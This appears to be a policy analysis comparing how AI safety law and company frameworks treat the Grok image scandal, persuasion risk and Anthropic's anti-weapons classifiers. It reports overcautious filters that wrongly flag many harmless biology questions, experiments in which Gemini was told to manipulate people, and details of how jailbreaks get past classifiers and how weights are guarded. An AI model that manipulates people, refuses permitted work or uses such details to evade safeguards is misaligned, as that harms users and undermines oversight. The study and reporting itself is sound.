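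The ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly nude adults if no intimate parts are visible and nobody is engaged in sexual activity. Many of the bikini edits from January would probably be legal under it, though the people in them might have other remedies under national law. The lawmakers wanted to allow uses such as virtual clothes fitting, and they described the ban as a justified but limited interference with free expression.

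National authorities supervise most of the AI Act's bans, as Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. A week before the ban on nudification tools took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Commission instead has the power to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms. It is supposed to begin with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, which in X's case omitted Grok.

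Models that anyone can download are even harder to police. Köver explains that if someone removes a model's safeguards, the law treats the result as a new system for which that person is liable. This protects researchers who publish models in good faith, but the rule will not help much if whoever removed the safeguards is anonymous. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, adds that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure and that European companies can still export AI systems that are illegal at home.

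### American law on catastrophe

In the United States, the main laws written for frontier developers address catastrophic risk, a different kind of harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, during the Grok surge. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and send the state's emergency services office summaries of their own assessments of that risk. SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the law's approach "very light-touch".

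The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. Either must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
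- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The reasoning resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for measuring marginal risk.

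Suppose a developer is assessing whether its new model could help someone release poison gas in a subway station and seriously injure 60 people. The number of injuries is high enough, there is one incident, and a chemical weapon is on the list, so whether the risk counts depends on the kind of help the model gives. If the model only repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook, the risk is excluded, even though the 60 people would be just as badly hurt. If it works out why the attacker's own procedure keeps failing, the risk counts, because no book contains that answer.

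A harder case is a model that gathers public facts from 40 obscure papers and arranges them into a workable plan that is not itself public. SB 53 does not specify how similar "substantially similar" must be, or how hard the public source may be to find. The better reading is that the exception for public information does not cover the plan, since assembling it may take expertise that the attacker lacks, but a developer could argue otherwise.

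The numbers also produce odd results. Two separate attacks that injured 40 people each would not qualify, although together they would hurt more people than the subway attack. Grok's images affected far more than 50 people, but they don't meet the definition because a picture made at a user's request is not a weapon, an unsupervised crime by the model or an escape from control. Humiliation, however severe, is also awkward to describe as "serious injury". The California attorney general's letter to xAI therefore relied on state laws about child abuse images, intimate deepfakes and unfair business practices.

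Two other states have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days. The legislature's original version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

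| Law | Main harm | Checks from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content and other risks from large platforms | Yearly independent audit; Commission investigations |
| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | National authorities, or the Commission for large platforms |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Published framework; incident reports to the state |
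| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The greater harm carries the smaller penalty. A company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion could owe up to $700 million for breaking the European ban on nudification. It could owe at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53, and only for failing to publish, report or follow its framework, since the law does not directly punish causing a catastrophe. One explanation is that the state laws are mainly meant to produce information. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in an explainer for the Carnegie Endowment, describe SB 53's measures as "evidence-generating". Another explanation is that legislators can pass stronger rules against a harm that voters have already seen.

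### Renamed institutes and the charge of censorship

The British government drew a similar line on February 14, 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start, so the new name may have changed the institute's public image more than its work.

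The same announcement introduced a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. So the worst of the Grok images fall inside the British institute's definition of a serious risk and outside California's. The British definition depends on whether something threatens security or is a crime, while California's depends on the number of casualties and how the model contributes to them.

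The American renaming was more hostile. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". That February, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". In July, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

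This is roughly the backlash that Christiano feared in 2022. But the administration distinguished rules about content from work on severe dangers when it suited its purposes. Its AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the "woke AI" order, called for deleting references to misinformation and diversity from federal guidance on AI risk. It also called for testing the most capable models for dangers to national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration objected mostly to rules about opinions and representation, though Lutnick's remark suggests that it did not always keep the distinction clear.

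Musk said that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. A week before the surge, the State Department had announced visa restrictions on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions. One of them was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

The charge is a weak defense of these particular images. Trump himself signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A December 2025 order against state AI laws directed officials not to propose overriding those on child safety. Virginia's suit depends largely on the accusation that the Musk companies deceived people by claiming to have safeguards they had not put in place, which a free-speech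 argument does not answer.

By the fall of 2026 the administration was itself asking for safety measures. On September 29, companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards those auditors will apply. Hiring an outside auditor still goes well beyond what SB 53 requires.

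### Whether the line is principled or convenient

The strongest argument for treating catastrophes separately is that nobody can learn from them safely. The Grok images did great harm, but people noticed within days, and X then reduced the harm by changing a setting. Victims can sue for damages, and regulators can write a better rule, as the EU did within the year. An engineered epidemic couldn't be handled this way, because it would be far advanced before anyone traced it to a model, and the damages could exceed what any developer could pay. So it makes sense to require plans and tests in advance for catastrophes, even if courts and regulators deal with most other harms afterward.

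That argument supports having a line but does not show where it should go. New York moved its threshold from 100 casualties toward California's 50 during negotiation, although nothing about epidemics had changed. A narrow definition is also easier to defend politically, because almost nobody defends help with nerve gas as free speech, whereas rules about sexual or political content divide voters and invite constitutional challenges. It suits developers too, most of whom already had frameworks about weapons and loss of control, and the law required them to publish and follow similar ones. The distinction therefore seems principled, though its exact boundary is convenient for lawmakers and developers.

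Critics object that serious harm to individuals falls below the threshold. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her may suffer for years, even though the incident hurt fewer than 50 people. The harm also adds up when many people suffer it in separate incidents. Silva made the same complaint about discrimination, which does not count as a catastrophe under most companies' frameworks, however often it happens.

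Harms outside SB 53 can still fall under other laws, but those laws have not worked well here. Almost a year after the images appeared, the Commission had not decided its case against X, and the American suits had only just begun. Harms outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also don't trigger its whistleblower protections or incident reporting. Suppose an employee at xAI had warned in December 2025 that a team of two or three could not control an image editor with tens of millions of users. SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers would not have covered the warning, because it did not concern catastrophic risk, although California's general whistleblower law might have. xAI also would not have had to report the flood of images to the state as a critical safety incident.

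Lowering the threshold to include intimate images would be a poor remedy, because thousands of incidents a day would then qualify and the few that might lead to mass death would be harder to find. It would be better to apply SB 53's methods to the lesser harms by requiring developers to publish their plans, report incidents quickly and protect employees who speak up about image abuse. The EU's Digital Services Act goes some way toward this, but X's reports omitted Grok, which shows that the usefulness of reporting depends heavily on who decides what a report must cover.

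### Finding on tests 1 and 6

Grok's images do not meet the first test, which is whether the harm could be catastrophic. They gravely harmed a great many people but did not threaten mass death, vast damage or loss of control. The measures X took in response were content moderation.

The sixth test is whether outsiders can check a measure, and passing it was supposed to indicate frontier safety. The Grok case partly passes, though it is plainly content moderation. Journalists and a nonprofit could count the images, and then see which requests Grok still granted, because it was posting the results in public. They could not do the same for its app and website. Audit laws don't support the test either, since large platforms in Europe already need a yearly audit of how they handle content, while no American state will require one for catastrophic risk until 2028.

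## Persuasion, which companies classify differently

Persuasion is harder to classify than Grok's sexual images, which were plainly a matter for content moderation. A persuasive chatbot might be a nuisance comparable to spam, or it might help a small group swing elections and manipulate officials. OpenAI first treated persuasion as a catastrophic risk, then handled it through its usage rules, and now lists it as a "systemic" risk in a document written to satisfy regulators. New criteria and new laws explain these changes better than any discovery about persuasion does.

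### In and out of OpenAI's framework

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four categories of catastrophic risk that the company would track. The others were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes human effort, such as a long private conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match:

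- Low: a low-quality article.
- Medium: typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- High: a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards on, and would stop developing one that still scored Critical. The company admitted that its thresholds were speculative. There is no obvious way to test whether a chatbot is as persuasive as a country-wide change agent.

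Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. It tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones it fails. It also wrote that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which suggests that it thought society could respond in time.

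The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), named three replacements: the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave; a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations (coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion). All three are forms of content moderation or access control. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

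The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even a Research Category. OpenAI uses this second list for dangers that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The complaint has some merit, because OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that list partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. If the problem with persuasion was that it is hard to measure, OpenAI could have put it there too.

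The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) under persuasion. The 2025 version puts social engineering under "long-range autonomy" and deception under "undermining safeguards", both of them Research Categories. OpenAI thus continued to study models that might manipulate people without human direction. It mainly moved to moderation the danger of a person using a model to sway others.

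### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Five months later, Google DeepMind instead announced a capability threshold for "harmful manipulation" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The definition doesn't specify a number of people or an amount of damage, and Google calls the threshold exploratory.

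Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) kept its manipulation threshold. It recommends the same security for the weights of a highly manipulative model as for those of a model that gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google argues against stricter security because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI had also pointed to society's defenses when it dropped its persuasion category, so the two companies describe the danger in similar terms but classify it differently.

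The European Union classifies persuasion as Google does. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can adopt voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The sample framework that METR (2025) wrote for developers lists the same four.

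OpenAI had to address persuasion again in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document serves as its safety framework under California's SB 53 and as its public summary under the European Code. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks it covers, with election interference among the examples. OpenAI probably included manipulation because of the Code, since swaying an election does not fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

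The document has much less on manipulation than on the other three risks. For those, OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable the harm is and describes three tiers of increasing danger. For manipulation, OpenAI gives no tiers and writes that it is "still in the early stages" of developing a method. It adds that many manipulation risks are best handled at the level of the whole system, for example by monitoring use after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand.

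In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. From May, OpenAI therefore had one policy that counted manipulation as a systemic risk and another that left persuasion out. The two policies don't contradict each other, because they define the risks they cover differently. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August.

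### What experiments have measured

Some of the best evidence comes from Google DeepMind's own tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investing and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favored one side. The rest discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while the model followed a hidden instruction to win them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers had told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other half, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and chose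 whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more minds | More people signed petitions; no clear effect on donations |
| Investing | Both versions changed more minds | More people staked their bonus; no clear effect on seeking advice |
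| Health | The manipulative version reversed more opinions; the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them | No clear effect |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the extra manipulation often made no difference to the outcome. On policy, the two versions persuaded people about equally well, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models persuaded people mainly by supplying many relevant facts.

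A content moderation filter trained to detect guilt trips and scare tactics would catch some of the least effective persuasion but miss a calm, well-informed argument for a hidden goal. Such an argument can look exactly like a good answer to an honest question.

The results show ordinary influence, not severe harm at scale. Participants were deciding whether to sign a petition, or whether to risk about a dollar on a made-up investment fund, about which few people would have firm opinions. The researchers asked for final opinions right after the conversation, when any effect was probably strongest. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's own account of the work, King (2026) warns that behavior in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior outside it.

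However, no ethical experiment could have shown severe harm, since researchers may not persuade people to do things that would ruin their lives. The studies also tested only private conversations, not the use of a model to write propaganda for a larger campaign, which is the misuse OpenAI mentions most. And small effects can matter if they reach enough people, since changing one vote in a hundred could decide a close election.

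The studies also can't place Gemini on OpenAI's 2023 scale, because they compared it with cards and not with human persuaders. Other experiments that Akbulut and colleagues cite did compare models with people, and found that models can be more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. That seems to be above Medium, which covered typical human writing and conversation, though it may be well short of a country-wide change agent. If OpenAI had kept its 2023 rule, it might by now have had to argue about whether it could release its own models.

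### The case for each list

The case for leaving persuasion to moderation is that most persuasion is legitimate. Doctors, teachers and charities all try to change what people believe and do. As with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, testing the model cannot distinguish honest uses of a paragraph from fraudulent ones. An influence operation is easier to recognize from the behavior of many accounts over several weeks. Propaganda, unlike an epidemic, can also be countered with argument, and there is usually time for opponents to respond and for voters to change their minds. A company that grades its models on political persuasion would also invite accusations of censorship.

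The first argument for a threshold is that a developer can monitor only its own customers, so it would learn nothing about a campaign run on stolen or openly published weights. Manipulation can also be dangerous without being slow or widespread, since it might be enough to persuade one official, or one engineer with access to a power grid. Above all, a threshold is supposed to be in place before any model reaches it, so the lack of a disaster so far is a poor reason not to have one, particularly when OpenAI itself once described superhuman persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

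OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be measurable makes sense for a policy that can delay a product, because a company cannot enforce a limit if it cannot detect when a model crosses it. But the requirement also means that the company has to do less about dangers that are less well understood. The Research Categories exist to correct for this, so leaving persuasion out of them is harder to defend than removing it from the main list. Present evidence justifies measuring a model's persuasiveness before release, which Google has shown a developer can do, but it does not justify withholding a model because it is persuasive.

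### What changes when a risk moves

OpenAI tests each new frontier model in every tracked category before release. An internal group of senior staff reviews the results, and the company may bring in outside evaluators. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories, this requirement no longer applied to it. The work passed to the people who write the usage rules and the investigators who look for abuse. The investigators can start only once people are using the model.

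A tracked risk can also delay a release, since a model at OpenAI's High threshold has to wait for its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders could still choose to hold back a dangerously persuasive model, but the Preparedness Framework no longer requires it. Before a general release at Google, a model that reached the manipulation threshold would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use. An internal body would also have to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's newer governance framework forbids deploying a model whose systemic risks, which in principle include manipulation, exceed acceptable levels, but without tiers it is unclear what result would be unacceptable.

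Finally, the public learns different things from the two companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company thinks manipulation could cause harm, and reports that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than material made without AI but not significantly more persuasive than earlier models. The model stayed below the level that would have triggered a closer look. Google has also published the materials for its experiments, so others can repeat them. OpenAI's reports on influence operations are useful, but they describe what some users did with its models and cannot show how persuasive the next model will be.

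*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment and its limited accountability to outsiders. A threshold also does not guarantee good behavior in the product. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports how often models agree to argue for conspiracy theories and harmful causes. Google's Gemini had become worse since earlier tests despite the company's threshold, while Claude and GPT models had improved, even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. The threshold concerns what a model is able to do, whereas refusing to write propaganda is ordinary moderation, so a company can do well at one and badly at the other.

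### Finding on tests 1 and 4

It is unclear whether persuasion meets the first test, that the harm could be catastrophic. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would easily meet it, but experiments so far have found only ordinary influence. The answer depends on how persuasive future models will be, and reasonable people disagree about that.

To pass the fourth test, a measure must rest on measured ability and on claims that could turn out to be false. Google's threshold partly passes because another team could repeat the experiments and find that Gemini 3 Pro is more manipulative than Google reported. However, inferring severe harm from changed opinions still requires judgment. OpenAI's usage rules fail because they forbid certain uses without claiming anything about what the model can do. Its governance framework also fails on this risk because it sets no threshold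 for manipulative ability that a model could be found to exceed.

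## Anthropic's filters against weapons and hacking help

People disagree about whether persuasion could cause a catastrophe, but hardly anyone doubts that a biological weapon could. To avoid helping someone build one, Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, a standard tool of content moderation.

Anthropic turned these classifiers on in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They are part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the stronger safeguards its policy required once a model could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

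Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed the protections, so it released the model with them on. It said it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

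### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

A threat model describes who might attack and how. Anthropic's threat model concerns someone with roughly an undergraduate science education, who would need help with a long process that often fails. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that such a person would have to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, including some at Deloitte and SecureBio, and kept the details secret to avoid giving anyone ideas.

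Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, because a novice needs reliable answers to nearly every question and usually cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. It does not try to block every isolated fact that someone could find in a textbook.

Some invented numbers show why universality matters. Suppose an attacker needs answers to $n$ questions, may try each one $k$ times, and gets past the filter on any given try with probability $q$. If the tries are independent, the chance of getting every answer is

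$$\left(1-(1-q)^k\right)^n$$

An attacker who needs answers to 30 questions and can ask each only once has practically no chance against a filter that stops 95% of tries. If the attacker can ask each question 100 times, the chance of getting all 30 answers rises to about 84%. A filter that performs well on single tries can therefore fail against a patient attacker, unless the company notices the repeated attempts and closes the account. With a universal jailbreak, nearly every try gets past the filter, so the attacker hardly needs to repeat any questions.

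Anthropic's policy required it to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities. The company interpreted this as placing significant obstacles along the most likely paths to a weapon, not as stopping every attempt. It also admitted that its threat model might be wrong, since a novice might get a useful plan in one short conversation and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thought this less likely and left it out of its main analysis.

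### How the classifiers work

Anthropic calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what people may and may not ask, and it covers harmless subjects, such as high-school chemistry, as well as forbidden ones. A model without refusal training writes thousands of questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Engineers then have other models translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

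In the original design, one classifier checks the question and another scores the answer as the model writes it. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off mid-sentence. When Anthropic released Opus 4, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test of these filters. The researchers invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype filters also refused a great many harmless requests. A more practical version blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model's own refusal training blocked 14%.

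The filters did less well in a later public challenge. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their answers were usually less detailed than those an unguarded model would have given. Anthropic warned that these results came from earlier classifiers and that the ones it deployed were smaller, so they might be easier to beat.

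The company therefore prepared for jailbreaks that get past its filters. It pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them, and checks conversations afterward with slower, more accurate classifiers. When it learns of a new jailbreak, it can generate thousands of variations and train an updated classifier in under an hour, though testing and installing the update can take days. In one trial, this kind of retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

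Anthropic also expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or as many as 73 days a year. Even at that rate, someone who needed steady help for weeks would keep losing access as Anthropic fixed each jailbreak.

### Whom the filters wrongly stop

The practical version that Sharma and colleagues tested refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or 3,800 in a million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. It also increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

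A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a much more efficient system. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an exchange is harmful. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already done most of the work. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests and needed 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation.

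Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent mistakes than two separate classifiers did, probably because the probe uses information from inside the model that the separate classifier lacks.

The averages don't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. One of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, and a quick update against new jailbreaks raised that to 21.5%. Most users never ask such questions, so a filter the public hardly notices can be a constant nuisance to biologists. Anthropic lets some vetted organizations use the model without these classifiers, but a student or independent researcher may have no organization to vouch for them.

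The newer system also seems harder to beat, though the evidence is weaker than the amount of testing might suggest. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and made 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The older system had 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found about four in the new system on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether testing turns up a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who does the testing and how hard they try.

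### Guarding the weights

Filters don't restrain a thief who has the model's weights, so the ASL-3 package also included more than 100 security measures to protect the weights. To get access, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. Because the weights are large, the limit slows down a thief and gives the company time to notice. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, for example, copying them would take more than 11 days. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary.

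The protection has large exceptions. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but not governments that target it specifically. Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". It defines these as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

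### When safeguards became load-bearing

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards keep people from using those abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that the leading companies relied on the first argument until May 2025. By the end of August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might be able to help extremists make biological weapons, so their claims of safety now depended on the safeguards.

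A filter can look like content moderation and matter far more. A broken weapons filter embarrasses the company if the model can't provide useful information about weapons, but it might contribute to many deaths if the model could guide a novice through the whole process. The filter's code could be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell how important the filter is without knowing what the model can do.

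Stein-Perlman had already doubted the companies' earlier evidence that their models were harmless, and judged the new evidence to be uneven:

| Company, August 2025 | Evidence about its filters | Security of its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fairly strong, but not a complete safety case | Adequate if true, apart from the exception for insiders |
| OpenAI | Fairly strong, but not a complete safety case | Did not specify which attackers it could stop |
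| Google DeepMind | Almost none published | Claim credible, but the level too low |
| xAI | Did not explain what its filters were | Claim very implausible |

Stein-Perlman also thinks filters address one of the easier problems. Most of the danger comes from future models, and it will be much harder to stop governments from stealing those models or to prevent misalignment. Companies largely know how to stop people from misusing a model that runs on company servers, and they could withdraw the model if misuse became serious. Stein-Perlman expects everyone to notice serious misuse before it becomes catastrophic, which is plausible for fraud or hacking but less so for an engineered epidemic.

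### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer would not need such a strong filter if the model had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents on dangerous biology removed. The stricter method discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler method used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

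The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on questions related to biological weapons, and in one format they did no better than chance. They did just as well as it did on tests of other knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 rounds of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but the models still lacked most of that knowledge. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it were far less durable. Further training soon undid them, even when it used harmless encyclopedia text.

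This supports Siddiqui and colleagues' distinction between suppressing an ability and removing it. However, the filtered models could still answer the questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web might look up much of what it never learned. They reply that someone with the same search tool could find the passage anyway. They also found that none of their defenses worked against further training combined with a helpful passage.

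The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about facts, which only roughly measure the ability to make a weapon. A much more capable model might also infer missing facts from the ordinary biology in its training data.

Filtering training data seems to work poorly against the material that moderators usually handle. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn rudeness from almost anywhere, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents. If they are right, preventing insults differs technically from preventing help with weapons, even though the same classifier can screen for both.

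Removal is also less flexible than filtering. Anthropic can switch off a classifier for a vaccine laboratory, but a model that never learned something can't help the laboratory with it unless it is given the documents. Removal would probably work even worse for hacking, because a model that can find and fix mistakes in software already knows much of what an attacker needs.

### Fable 5's visible filters

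Hacking became the central problem in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, and only those safeguards kept the public from using these abilities.

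When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or distillation, the system sent it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Rerouting a request is gentler than refusing it, since a user with an innocent question still gets an answer. The distillation filter mainly protects Anthropic's business. Fable 5 also limited AI development work in ways users could not see.

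The fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions, according to Winsome Marketing, which quotes Anthropic as saying that it had "deliberately tuned" the safeguards conservatively. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues reported, because a session can include many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests, flagging 0.25% of requests could affect about 5% of sessions. Fable 5's filters were probably still much stricter than theirs, partly because they covered more subjects.

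Anthropic later explained how the classifiers were supposed to sort requests about cybersecurity:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests; finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
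| Benign | Debugging; installing security updates; studying malware | Allow |

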